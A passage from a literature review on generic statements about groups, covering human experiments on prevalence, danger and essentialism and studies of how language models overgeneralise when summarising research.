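Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller (2026) nevertheless argue in *Why boys cry and don't cry* that people compare groups by default. They say that people who take a generic as a description judge it by how common the trait is in the group compared with an alternative group. "Boys cry" might sound true to someone comparing boys with grown men and false to someone comparing them with girls. This could explain why people disagree about a generic even when they agree on the figures. However, the alien experiment suggests that people rely mainly on prevalence when they have a table in front of them.

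People usually learn about groups one member at a time, and the order can matter. Rothermund and Deutsch (2025), in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, had participants read about eight members of one invented kind and then eight members of another. In the first experiment, the kinds were sea creatures with human faces and traits such as creativity. Some traits occurred in only one kind, and others were equally common in both.

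Participants accepted generics about distinctive traits more often than generics about shared ones, but only for the kind they had learned about second. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments with physical traits, including one in which half the participants read about stones instead of creatures. Rothermund and Deutsch propose that people learning about a second group notice how it differs from the one they already know, whereas they had nothing to compare the first group with. They note that people typically learn about minorities and outsiders later. Someone who grew up among locals may therefore remember what seems unusual about immigrants without having formed a view of what is unusual about locals.

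In the first two experiments, more than 60% of participants accepted generics about traits that only two of the eight members had. In the third, participants first had to say whether they remembered at least one member with the trait, and they then accepted far fewer generics. Some of the earlier participants may have judged "Aquarids are creative" by whether they remembered any creative Aquarid. Rothermund and Deutsch also suggest that the added question made people think about how many members had the trait.

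### How a listener gets from a generic to a number

Tessler and Goodman's model explains why people might accept a generic at a low prevalence and still infer a high one from it. The listener doesn't know what threshold the prevalence has to exceed. If she considers every threshold equally likely, she multiplies the probability she gives each possible prevalence by that prevalence, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

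Suppose a listener has never thought about how common a certain trait is in a group. Most traits she can think of are rare, but a few are widespread, so she considers three possibilities.

| Possible prevalence | Belief before | Belief × prevalence | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.61 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.148 | 1.00 |

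Her average estimate rises from 14.8% to about 72% after she hears the generic, because the generic makes 1% very unlikely and she has little reason to expect anything between 1% and 50%.

The model also covers the speaker. As Cella and colleagues explain, the speaker uses the generic if hearing it would raise the probability that the listener assigns to the true prevalence. In the example, hearing the generic multiplies the probability she assigns to each prevalence *x* by *x*/0.148, which raises it for every prevalence above 14.8% and lowers it for every prevalence below. A speaker could therefore use the generic for a trait that 20% of the group have, although the listener would then expect about 72%.

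The gap shrinks when listeners know more. Suppose someone knows that 99% of animal species never carry malaria, and that in the remaining species 1% of the animals do. If she hears "mosquitoes carry malaria", she rules out a prevalence of zero and concludes that 1% of mosquitoes carry it. The model explains how a generic can be acceptable at a very low prevalence without misleading an informed listener. It less easily explains the finding that generics about peoples and animals led to similar estimates, because participants began with different expectations about the two.

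### Dangerous traits

Leslie hypothesises that people need fewer cases to accept a generic about a striking property. The reasoning, as Hermans and colleagues summarise it, is that failing to avoid something harmful is usually worse than avoiding something harmless, so it helps to generalise quickly about dangers. Cimpian and colleagues found support for Leslie's hypothesis in 2010. Participants accepted generics about dangerous traits, such as fur that sheds particles that make breathing impossible, more readily than generics about plain silver fur.

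However, their sentences about dangerous traits were longer than the plain ones, and some added that no other animal had the trait. Cella and colleagues compared short sentences of similar length, such as "Xs hunt strangers" and "Xs hide underground", and found that danger did not affect acceptance of sentences about either animals or people. They then retested the original animal sentences, along with a version about people that replaced the dangerous fur with a dangerous sprayer, and again found no difference. Reuter and colleagues also found no sign that people require a lower prevalence for "deadly red feathers" than for "red feathers".

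Other experiments do find an effect. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* reports a small one, only for traits that about half the group had (−0.09 for dangerous traits against −0.23 for harmless ones). *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* concludes from three experiments and a new analysis of Cella and colleagues' data that people accept generics about high-impact features more readily, especially at low prevalence. The effect is probably not large, since the result depends on how researchers analyse the same data. Danger may also matter mainly when the trait is distinctive. Bian and Cimpian (2021) tested only distinctive traits and found that people accepted more generics about the dangerous ones.

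The evidence is weaker still for groups of people. Tasimi, Gelman and colleagues (2017) compared threatening traits, such as being dangerous, with positive ones, such as being helpful. The type of trait affected which generics people accepted about animals and artifacts, but not about social categories. As Cella and colleagues point out, the study had no neutral traits, so generics about threatening and helpful traits might both be easier to accept than generics about neutral ones. None of this refutes Leslie's account of what happens after a terrorist attack, since a sentence about an invented group does not frighten anyone. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that people accept a generic about a social group on very few cases just because the trait is alarming.

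Danger does seem to lower listeners' estimates of how common a trait is. In the experiment with "Xs hunt strangers", participants inferred a lower prevalence from generics about dangerous traits than from neutral ones. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall (2019) found something similar when they told adults and children about invented creatures called Ackles. After hearing that "Ackles love to play with toys", participants were more willing to expect the same of a new Ackle than they were after hearing the matching sentence about fire. The comparison is imperfect, because toys are more fun than fire, and playing with fire endangers mainly the Ackle.

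Tessler and Goodman's model predicts these lower estimates, since listeners know that dangerous traits are usually rare. A rival account by van Rooij and Schulz predicts higher ones, because on that account frightening features seem more representative of a group and therefore more common.

Generics about dangerous traits can do harm even when listeners give lower estimates of how common the trait is. Cella and colleagues cite evidence that people understand them as claims about what the members are disposed to do. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" conveys that all ticks can pick it up, even if few have. Likewise, someone who hears "nurses steal from patients" may estimate that few nurses have stolen anything and still conclude that nurses are the sort of people who would.

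### Whether "most" and "some" leave a gap too

Reuter and colleagues doubt that the gap is unique to generics. They asked some participants what minimum percentage would make a sentence true, and others what percentage they would infer if it were true. Both groups could choose any whole number from 0 to 100, which avoided the averaging problem in the earlier research. The sentences were generics or contained "most", "some", "usually" or "typically".

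In the first study, with 114 participants and harmless traits, the inferred percentage was about 10 points higher than the minimum for each of those four words. The difference for generics was in the same direction but not statistically significant. In the second study, with 104 participants and dangerous traits, the difference was significant for generics and for all four words.

People also set a higher minimum prevalence for generics than for "most", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that generics need little evidence. The results probably depend on how the question is asked. Someone who reads that 30% of lorches have purple feathers may accept "lorches have purple feathers" as a loose summary, but name a much higher figure when asked what the sentence requires. The evidence that people infer a high prevalence from an unfamiliar generic is stronger than the evidence that they accept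 one at a low prevalence.

Reuter and colleagues attribute the general gap to how people usually use these expressions. Listeners assume the speaker has an ordinary case in mind, not the bare minimum. If your roommate asks you to buy some apples, lemons and cookies, you don't bring home one of each, even though that would strictly satisfy the request. If a company advertises that some of its cereal boxes contain a toy, and only 2 in every 100,000 do, the advertisement is true but parents will feel cheated.

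Listeners may therefore still infer the wrong figure when "some" or "most" replaces a generic. The replacement can still help, because the error depends on the figure they infer as well as on the size of the gap. In the 2010 experiment, people inferred 78% from "most" and about 95% from a generic.

### When the speaker knows only a low figure

Speakers often consider what listeners are likely to infer. *Generics and Quantified Generalizations* found that speakers in neutral or cooperative situations reliably chose sentences whose implied prevalence was close to the true one. When speakers had a reason to mislead, many chose sentences that were strictly true but suggested the wrong prevalence. A listener who trusts the speaker therefore has good reason to take a generic as a sign that the trait is common.

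Suppose a chatbot knows that 15% of a city's nurses were late last month, and tells a user that nurses there are late. If the user starts with the beliefs in the table, her average estimate is 14.8% before she hears the generic and about 72% after. Her first estimate was almost exactly right, so she would have been better informed if the chatbot had said nothing about nurses in general.

She may also conclude that nurses are late more often than other workers. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie note in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* that people take "girls wear pink" to imply that many girls wear pink and that more girls than boys do. The chatbot's 15% figure is no evidence that nurses are late more often than others, since 20% of the city's teachers might have been late in the same month.

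When listeners expect a trait to be rare, a generic raises their estimate by fewer percentage points but can still distort their beliefs. In Tessler and Goodman's model, the person in the earlier example who expected about 1% of nurses to steal would double her estimate on hearing "nurses steal from patients". She would also double it on meeting one randomly chosen nurse who steals. If the speaker's only evidence was that 1% of nurses steal, the listener's original estimate was correct and the generic made it too high.

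## Whether generics and group nouns make people believe in inborn group natures

A listener who hears "nurses steal from patients" might blame low pay or a dishonest nature. The generic includes no cause, so psychologists have tested which kind of cause people infer.

Two reviews from 2025 disagree. Rhodes and colleagues conclude that generics about groups of people encourage psychological essentialism, or belief in a hidden shared nature, especially in children. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that the effect is less direct, depends on what the generic describes and is not unique to generics. Rhodes and co-authors Gelman and Leslie produced much of the early evidence, while Sterken, a co-author of the critical review, worked on a study that found no effect. Children and adults responded differently in several experiments. Most chatbot users are adults, so the adult results matter more for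 how a chatbot should word its replies.

### The Zarpie picture books

In 2012 Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek introduced three- and four-year-olds and adults to an invented people called Zarpies. Each page of a 16-page picture book showed one Zarpie with an unusual trait, such as eating flowers. Everyone saw the same pictures, but some participants heard generics ("Zarpies love to eat flowers"). Others heard about an individual, either with the group's name ("This Zarpie loves to eat flowers") or without it ("This one loves to eat flowers").

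The researchers then asked questions such as whether a child born to a Zarpie but adopted by another family would turn out like its birth mother or its adoptive mother. They counted "like its birth mother" as an essentialist answer. Both children and adults gave more essentialist answers after generics than after either kind of sentence about individuals.

Leshin and colleagues found the same pattern in children in 2021, in a large, preregistered online experiment. They asked whether being a Zarpie causes a Zarpie's behaviour, whether a Zarpie could behave differently, whether the behaviour is inherited and how many other Zarpies share it. Rhodes and colleagues add that such effects last at least several days and begin to appear between the ages of two and a half and three.

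These experiments resemble a conversation in which a user describes one nurse. A participant who heard "Zarpies love to eat flowers" had seen only one Zarpie eat flowers, and the generalization to other Zarpies came from the sentence.

Rhodes and colleagues explain the effect by what children think the speaker means. A parent who tells a child that boys play baseball could have mentioned one boy, or children in general. The child assumes that the parent chose "boys" for a reason, and concludes that boys are a real category in nature with features of their own. One experiment supports the idea that children reason about the speaker. Children who heard that Zarpies, an invented people, are good at painting inferred that another invented people, the Gorps, are not, but did so reliably only when the speaker seemed to know about both groups.

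Studies of real families suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Parents who used a larger proportion of generics when talking about gender had children with more essentialist views of gender, even when the generics contradicted stereotypes, as "girls play football" does. However, parents who already explain racial disparities by something intrinsic to the groups also use more generics about race, so their children may learn the belief from the generics or from other things their parents say and do.

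### Alike without being born alike

*Generics designate kinds but not always essences* (Noyes and Keil, 2019) separated two beliefs that the Zarpie questions had combined. Someone who regards a group as a kind thinks there is a reason its members are alike, so learning about one tells you about the others. Someone who essentialises the group also thinks that the reason is natural and lies inside the members. Soldiers, for example, get up early and march in step. Most people would call them a kind while knowing that the army trained them to do both.

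Noyes and Keil had adults read either generics about an invented people called Vawns or statements about individual Vawns. To measure belief in a kind, they asked questions such as whether all Vawns are basically the same beneath the surface and whether a fact about one Vawn is probably true of others. To measure belief in an essence, they asked whether something internal or microscopic causes Vawns' behaviour, whether people invented the category, whether people decide its boundary and whether a Vawn can ever stop being one. Neufeld and colleagues report that generics had a large effect on belief in a kind and a small effect on belief in an essence.

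Generics about biological traits also made adults more essentialist, but generics about cultural or neutral traits did not. "Men grow beards" is a generic about a biological trait, unlike "nurses are late". On this evidence, an adult who reads that nurses are late may well conclude that nurses have something in common, but is less likely to conclude that their lateness is inborn.

Noyes and Keil then tested 240 American children aged four to nine (*There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, 2020). Every child heard 16 generics about an invented people called Vawnsies. Half the children heard biological generics, for example that Vawnsies feel sick when they drink milk, and the rest heard cultural ones, for example that Vawnsies believe fish talk to God.

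The researchers tested whether the children saw Vawnsies as a kind by asking questions such as whether a boy has freckles on his feet because he is a Vawnsie. The children said yes 87% of the time. They then heard about a baby born to a Vawnsie mother but raised by an American woman, and judged whether the baby would have various Vawnsie traits. They said it would 65% of the time for biological traits and 27% for cultural ones.

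The contrast depended on age. Six- and seven-year-olds expected the baby to have biological traits 69% of the time and cultural traits 23% of the time. Four- and five-year-olds did not distinguish the two, but they did not assume that everything was inborn, since they expected the baby to have the traits only 38% of the time, less often than chance.

The results count against the idea that young children assume every kind is natural. But they cannot show how much generics add to essentialism, because every child heard generics. If other children had heard the cultural traits described only as facts about individual Vawnsies, the figure for those children might have been lower than 27%.

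A user who writes "nurses are late" does not thereby show that she thinks nurses are born prone to lateness. In the 2012 research, parents whom experimenters led to hold essentialist views about Zarpies more than doubled their use of generics about them. But Noyes and Keil found in 2019 that adults used more generics whenever they thought a category was a kind, whether its basis was natural or social. The parents may therefore have been responding to the idea that Zarpies are a distinct kind of people, and not specifically to the idea that they are born that way. Neufeld and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Bailey and Knobe, in which biological, essentialist descriptions of invented groups did not make people more willing to endorse generics about those groups.

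### Whether "most" has the same effect

The Zarpie experiments compared generics with sentences about one individual. Jennifer Saul objected that this comparison does not isolate the effect of generics, since "most Zarpies" or "many Zarpies" might encourage essentialism just as much. In *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but not Essentializing* (2021), Hoicka, Saul and colleagues tested this on 100 children aged five and six and 140 adults.

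Neither generics nor sentences with "most" or "many" increased essentialism in either age group. All three made adults, and to a lesser extent children, more likely to expect the same trait in other Zarpies, and for adults "most" and "many" did so more than generics. Sentences about "this Zarpie" offered no more protection than sentences about "some" Zarpies. In a second study, with another 100 children and 112 adults, generics again did not increase essentialism, and neither did pictures suggesting that a large share of Zarpies had the trait.

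Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because the questions may have missed a small change. But the study is hard to reconcile with the view that generics easily and powerfully produce essentialism in adults. It also suggests that replacing "nurses are late" with "most nurses are late" will not stop readers from expecting the next nurse to be late, which is a reasonable expectation if the statistic is true.

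*How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs* (Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for the other side. Participants read generics, quantified statements or statements about individuals concerning invented groups, then rated the groups on ten dimensions of essentialism. Those who read generics held broadly more essentialist views than the others, and saw the groups as natural kinds about which one can infer a great deal. If this result holds up, using "most" instead of a generic has an advantage beyond suggesting a lower prevalence to listeners.

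Rhodes and colleagues have a different reply to the point about quantifiers, which is that children rarely hear sentences such as "many girls wear pink" and understand generics before they understand words such as "most". Even if "many" had the same effect as a generic, children would hear far fewer examples of it. This is a good reason to study generics in childhood, but it has little bearing on adults who read chatbots' answers, which often contain percentages and words such as "many".

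Young children tend to remember many kinds of quantified statements as generics. Adults do this less often, and mainly with "all", "most" and "many". They do not show the same tendency with "some". An adult told something about "most nurses" may therefore remember it as being about "nurses", but is more likely to remember "some nurses" correctly.

### What counts as essentialism

The experiments disagree partly because researchers measure different things. Suppose a questionnaire averages four scores: how much group membership explains a trait, how fixed the trait is, whether it is inherited, and how many members share it. If generics raise only the last score, by 40 points, the average rises by 10. A reader who sees only the average may conclude that generics made people believe in an inborn nature, even though the answers about inheritance did not change.

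Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo, in *When Generic Language does not Promote Psychological Essentialism*, make a similar point about how many members of a group share a trait. People can expect a trait to be widespread because everyone in the group faces the same conditions. If Zarpies live among giants, they might all sleep in trees to avoid being stepped on, and a Zarpie who moved away could sleep on the ground.

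Rhodes and colleagues reply that no single measure can settle the question, because essentialism consists of separable beliefs. One is that a category is natural, with sharp boundaries, hidden similarities among its members and no way to leave it. Another is that an underlying cause, such as blood or genes, produces its members' traits. Generics may strengthen one belief without affecting the other. They argue that Noyes and Keil's 2019 study, for example, cannot support a general conclusion that generics do not promote essentialism.

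The reply is a reasonable objection to that study, because the labels on its measures are open to dispute. Three of the four questions in its essence measure concern whether the category has natural boundaries and permanent members, and only one concerns an internal cause. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists would say the study's kind measure is closer to what most researchers mean by essentialism. The belief that all Vawns are basically the same underneath does sound like a belief in a shared nature. If the kind measure is counted as a measure of essentialism, generics had a large effect on essentialism.

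But if an effect on any one strand is enough to support the claim that generics cause essentialism, the claim becomes very hard to refute. The strands also have different practical consequences. Someone who thinks nurses are all alike will misjudge Ana, who is always on time, while someone who thinks nurses' lateness is inborn will also see no point in giving them a better schedule. A developer choosing how a chatbot should word its answers therefore needs to know how the wording affects each belief separately.

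The reviews differ less on this point than their conclusions suggest. Rhodes and colleagues say that generics may lead people to see categories as natural kinds more consistently than they lead people to believe in an underlying cause. They also accept that adults, unlike young children, take account of whether a generic describes biology or culture. For adults, there is fairly strong evidence that generics make a group seem uniform, but the evidence that generics about social behaviour make its nature seem inborn is weak and mixed.

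### Stating a cause outside the group

A speaker can add a structural explanation, for example that nurses are late because of their rota. In 2018 Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo told adults and children aged five and six that children in an invented category play a made-up ball game. They presented this pattern in ways that suggested it was due to either the children themselves or their circumstances. According to Neufeld and colleagues, both adults and children readily gave structural explanations when cued to do so. Without such cues, most explained the pattern by something internal to the players, though this tendency was weaker at older ages.

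Vasilyeva and Lombrozo tested adults again in 2020, using fictional immigrants called Borunians. Participants read generics such as "Borunians work in poorly-paid jobs" and "Borunians have babies with low birth weight". The accompanying explanations included restrictive government regulations and a lack of prenatal care, according to Ritchie, Curiel and colleagues in *The Scope of Generic Generalizations*. Adults who read these explanations attributed the low pay to external barriers rather than a poor work ethic. Without a structural cue, internal explanations were again more common. The Borunian generics are about social and economic circumstances, so adults may blame a trait on the people who have it even if they do not think it is inborn.

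Children can also use structural information. In a 2020 experiment, Vasilyeva and colleagues taught 223 children aged three to eight about Zarpies and a second people, the Lollies. Zarpies talk loudly, look up as they walk and sleep in tall trees, while Lollies talk quietly, look down and sleep in caves. Some children heard only these generics. Others also learned that Zarpies live among giants and look up to spot them, while Lollies live among elves and look down to avoid treading on them. A third set of children heard about individuals, with no mention of giants or elves.

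The researchers then told the children that Zarpies paint sparkling stripes on their hair, and asked why. An internal answer was that Zarpies like rainbow hair, and a structural one was that the stripes help the giants see them. Compared with plain generics, the structural information cut the odds of an internal answer by 73% among children aged three to five and by 93% among those aged six to eight. It also made children less likely to expect a baby raised by the other group to resemble its birth mother.

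On both tasks, children who heard plain generics answered much like children who heard only about individuals, so the generics did not measurably increase essentialism. This is a second failure to find the original effect, this time in children and with an adoption question like the one used in 2012. The structural explanation did reduce essentialism.

Rhodes and colleagues describe a less encouraging result from an experiment by Benitez and colleagues (2022). Children heard that a trait had either an internal cause (Zarpies are born with stripes in their hair) or an external one (Zarpies learn from others to paint the stripes). Some heard this in a generic and others in a sentence about one Zarpie. With either cause, children who heard generics saw the group as more coherent and its traits as more innate and inflexible than children who heard about one Zarpie did. Adults viewed traits as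 innate after generics about biological features but not after generics about social ones.

The two child experiments do not directly contradict each other. Vasilyeva and colleagues compared generics that had an external explanation with generics that had none, while Benitez and colleagues compared generics with statements about individuals when both had the same explanation. An explanation might therefore reduce essentialism without removing the generic's entire effect. The giants were also a simple, vivid cause that explained many traits at once. Rhodes and colleagues think young children find abstract causes, such as policies and social norms, much harder to use.

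Invented groups such as the Borunians have an advantage in this research because participants have never met or read about their members. In Shapira and colleagues' second experiment, adding a structural explanation to the generics reduced essentialism about invented groups but slightly increased it about real ones, such as Mexican immigrants.

This finding is a serious warning because chatbot users ask about real groups. One sentence about labour law may not change the view a reader already has of Mexican immigrants. That would account for the explanation's failure to help, but not for the rise in essentialism. The rise was slight and comes from one conference study, which is too little to show that explanations usually increase essentialism. But developers cannot assume that wording that worked for Borunians will work for Mexicans, and would need to test it on the groups users ask about.

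### Nouns, adjectives and trait words

Speakers can also make a group seem uniform through the words they use for its members and their behaviour. In *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, Beukeboom (2025) argues that a stereotype arises when speakers generalise from particular people to a whole category and, at the same time, from a particular act to a lasting characteristic. The table shows how this applies to the late nurse.

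| Who the sentence is about | A single act | A habit | A character trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | "Ana arrived at 10.20 for a ten o'clock visit." | "Ana arrives late." | "Ana is unreliable." |
| Part of the group | "Three nurses from the clinic arrived after ten." | "Nurses from the clinic arrive late." | "Nurses from the clinic are unreliable." |
| The whole group | none | "Nurses arrive late." | "Nurses are unreliable." |

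The top left cell describes what someone saw, and the bottom right cell is a stereotype. People can move from the first to the second very quickly in conversation. In Beukeboom's example, a speaker mentions that Lucy helped her mother yesterday and adds that girls are really helpful.

The psychologists Gün Semin and Klaus Fiedler developed a scale for the movement from act to trait. A verb such as "hits" describes an act that anyone present could have seen. "Hurts" covers many different acts and requires some interpretation, and "hates" describes a state of mind that nobody can observe. An adjective such as "aggressive" does not refer to any event. For the nurse, the steps might run from "arrived at 10.20" through "kept her patient waiting" and "doesn't care about punctuality" to "unreliable". With each step, the reader learns more about the nurse's supposed character and gets fewer details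 that anyone could check.

People tend to describe behaviour that fits a stereotype in abstract terms and behaviour that contradicts it in concrete terms. If a man and a woman both cry, a writer may say that the man is crying and that the woman is emotional. Readers then treat his crying as an event and hers as part of her character. Beukeboom reports that concrete descriptions of unexpected behaviour lead readers to see it as less essential to the person. Negations have a similar effect. "The professor is not smart" implies that people expect professors to be smart and that this one is an exception.

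Naming a group with a noun can also make a habit sound like part of who a person is. In a 1999 experiment that Beukeboom cites, Gelman and Heyman told children about people with unusual habits, such as a girl who eats a lot of carrots. Some children heard that she was "a carrot-eater", and others that she "eats carrots whenever she can". The children who heard the noun judged the habit to be more stable, although both descriptions report the same behavior.

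Beukeboom cites research, including work by Carnaghi and colleagues, that found nouns make a category seem more like a single coherent group than adjectives or descriptive phrases do. A single noun also reduces a person to one category. "The German" gives only a nationality, while "the 30-year-old woman from Germany" also gives her age and sex, so a reader can think of her in several ways.

These findings concern how unified a group seems and how stable a trait seems. They are only indirect evidence about belief in an inborn nature, since a reader can think of vegetarians as a definite group without supposing that anyone is born vegetarian. Most of the experiments also used isolated sentences written by researchers. Beukeboom notes that little research has examined language people produce freely, so nobody knows how much one noun matters in a long answer that also contains figures and explanations.

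The evidence does not suggest that a model should avoid naming groups. In the family studies that Rhodes and colleagues describe, children's essentialism and bias were related to the share of their parents' gender and race labels that was generic, not to how often parents used such labels overall. Parents who more often used labels for individuals, as in "this girl plays football", had children with less essentialist views of gender. These are correlations in families with young children, but they fit the Zarpie experiments, in which the words "this Zarpie" had less effect than a generic.

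### Which changes of wording have evidence behind them

Describing an individual instead of the group is the change with the best support in adults. In *Learning about Inductive Potential from Generic Statements*, Zhang, Leslie and colleagues randomly assigned 284 American adults to hear 16 generics about Zarpies, 16 statements about individual Zarpies, or nothing, a condition the original Zarpie study lacked. Everyone then imagined a Zarpie with a new trait, such as painting its hands yellow, and estimated what percentage of Zarpies shared it.

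Compared with hearing nothing, hearing generics raised these estimates and hearing statements about individuals lowered them. Some of the gap between the two in earlier experiments may therefore come from the statements about individuals, in which case generics have a smaller effect than the gap suggests. The estimates measure how uniform people thought Zarpies were, not whether they thought the traits were inborn.

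Zhang and colleagues explain both effects with a model of what listeners learn about a category. They call the chance that any given trait is linked to the category its coherence. In the simplest version, each generic about a new trait counts as one success, like a coin landing heads. If a listener starts with every value of coherence from 0 to 1 equally likely and hears *n* such generics, her average estimate becomes

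(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

One generic raises it from 50% to 67%, and sixteen raise it to about 94%. The experiments usually gave participants many generics about people they had never heard of, so a single generic about nurses in a chatbot's reply should have a smaller effect. A user who asks a chatbot many questions about the same group may come closer to the experimental conditions.

Taken literally, "this Zarpie eats flowers" is about only one Zarpie. But a listener may reason that the speaker could have used the generic, "Zarpies eat flowers", and chose not to, which suggests that the trait isn't typical. If chatbot users reason the same way, "this nurse was late" avoids a claim about nurses in general and also gives a weak hint that the lateness was specific to that incident.

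Denying a generic may do less to prevent essentialism than changing the subject of the sentence from the group to an individual. Rhodes and colleagues describe an experiment in which children overheard one person say that Zarpies have striped hair and another disagree. The children became more essentialist when the reply was "No they don't!" than when it was "No, this Zarpie has striped hair." As Wodak and colleagues warned, a flat denial leaves the idea of a shared nature in place, while the second reply moves the conversation to an individual. No comparable result for adults is available, but a chatbot can answer "that nurse was late" instead of "nurses are not late" without losing information, provided it also gives any figures it has.

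Adults understand that a general statement about a group may apply only in one place. Ritchie and colleagues told 63 adults and 137 children aged four to seven about an invented people called Sapers. In most countries most Sapers wear headbands, but on Zolua island most wear straw hats. Some participants judged whether "Sapers wear straw hats" belonged on a poster about Sapers on the island. Others judged the same sentence for a poster about Sapers around the world. Adults accepted it far more readily for the island poster. Children aged six and seven made the same distinction less sharply. Those aged four and five accepted the sentence about equally for both posters, as though Sapers everywhere shared the island's custom.

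This result supports writing "nurses in this city" when the evidence comes from one city, at least for adult readers. But the participants already knew what Sapers wear in each place, and the researchers asked them only whether a sentence fitted a poster. So the experiment shows that adults can read a generic as local when its setting is clear, but not that naming the place makes them less likely to explain the clothing by something about the Sapers themselves.

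There is less direct evidence for replacing a noun with a longer phrase. Rhodes and colleagues predict from their theory that generics encourage essentialism when they use simple nouns, such as "boys", but not when they use heavily modified phrases, such as "hazel-eyed Brooklyn boys". The rest of the sentence also matters. "People who migrated work low-wage jobs" avoids the noun "immigrants" but is still a generic about the same people, and it gives no more information about how many of them have such jobs or why. "This nurse arrived at 10.20" makes no claim about the profession, even though it uses the noun, because it describes one act by one person.

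## How language models generalise about groups

Whether a model generalises too readily about groups depends partly on the task. A researcher can ask it to rate the statement "nurses are late", search its ordinary answers for similar sentences, or play a user who is sure there is a pattern and wants the model to agree. A model that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still form biased associations, much as people with egalitarian beliefs can show subtle biases.

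### Summaries that turn results into generics

The most detailed evidence on how models word general claims comes from summaries of research. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They chose the four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2) in January 2024 and tested the six newer ones (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek) in March 2025. Most of the summaries were of abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones.

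Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text's conclusion as "generalised" if it contained at least one of three things:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people in the study
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should prescribe a treatment

Otherwise they counted it as "restricted". By these rules, "14 of the 20 nurses asked had been late that month" is restricted, while "nurses are late" is generalised in two ways, because it drops the number and changes the tense.

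Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one for each set of instructions the model received.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

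The paper's headline figure is that ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, after subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already generalised. The 73% understates how consistently LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised when asked for accuracy, because only 80 abstracts were restricted to begin with and LLaMA 3.3 turned 73 of them (91%) into generalised summaries.

One of the abstracts reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, so a doctor reading it could not tell that the trial covered only half a year. In the older models, for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown, the most common change was from a quantified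 claim to a generic.

Across the models, asking for a summary without inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

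Human experts generalised less than the models they were compared with. The short summaries of medical articles that NEJM Journal Watch publishes for doctors were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the human summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, about 68% of the model summaries would, which is a little over twice the share rather than nearly five times. The human writers were experts writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalised more.

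Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the threshold. It produced 40 generalised summaries from the medical abstracts, and ChatGPT-4.5, which did differ significantly, produced 41. The Claude counts on the plain request also rose from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 and then 40, so the trend towards broader summaries in newer models may have included Claude.

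The test compares each summary with its source, not with the facts, so some of the broader claims may be true. But a user who asks for a summary can't tell that the model, not the researchers, made the claim general. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is part of the cause. Developers adjust models using ratings from people, who may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a precise and complicated one.

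Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment in print on models released since March 2025, so its percentages may not hold for current ones. Later research on other kinds of text is consistent with its findings. Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, scored argumentative essays by how many of their clauses were generic, and models' essays scored higher than human ones. They suggest that some models keep even highly generic essays well organised, which could make an argument look like information. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the frequency of words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Authors may have stopped hedging for other reasons, so this is only indirect evidence about the models.

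### What leads a model to accept a generic

*Generics in science communication* found that models rated scientific generics higher than both laypeople and experts did, and suggests that models may write so many generics because they rate them too highly. To find out what such ratings depend on, Abassy and colleagues tested twelve models in 2026. Six were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B). Four were larger models that answered directly (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash), and two were reasoning models (Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash).

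Each model rated the acceptability, prevalence and cue validity of the 84 generics from the human study by Ryu and colleagues and 732 that people had written online. The models combined prevalence and cue validity in roughly the way people do, but these two factors explained only 3% to 42% of the variation in each model's acceptability ratings of the 84 generics, compared with 55% for people. Part of the gap is noise, because a human score averages many participants' answers while each model gave one whole number per question.

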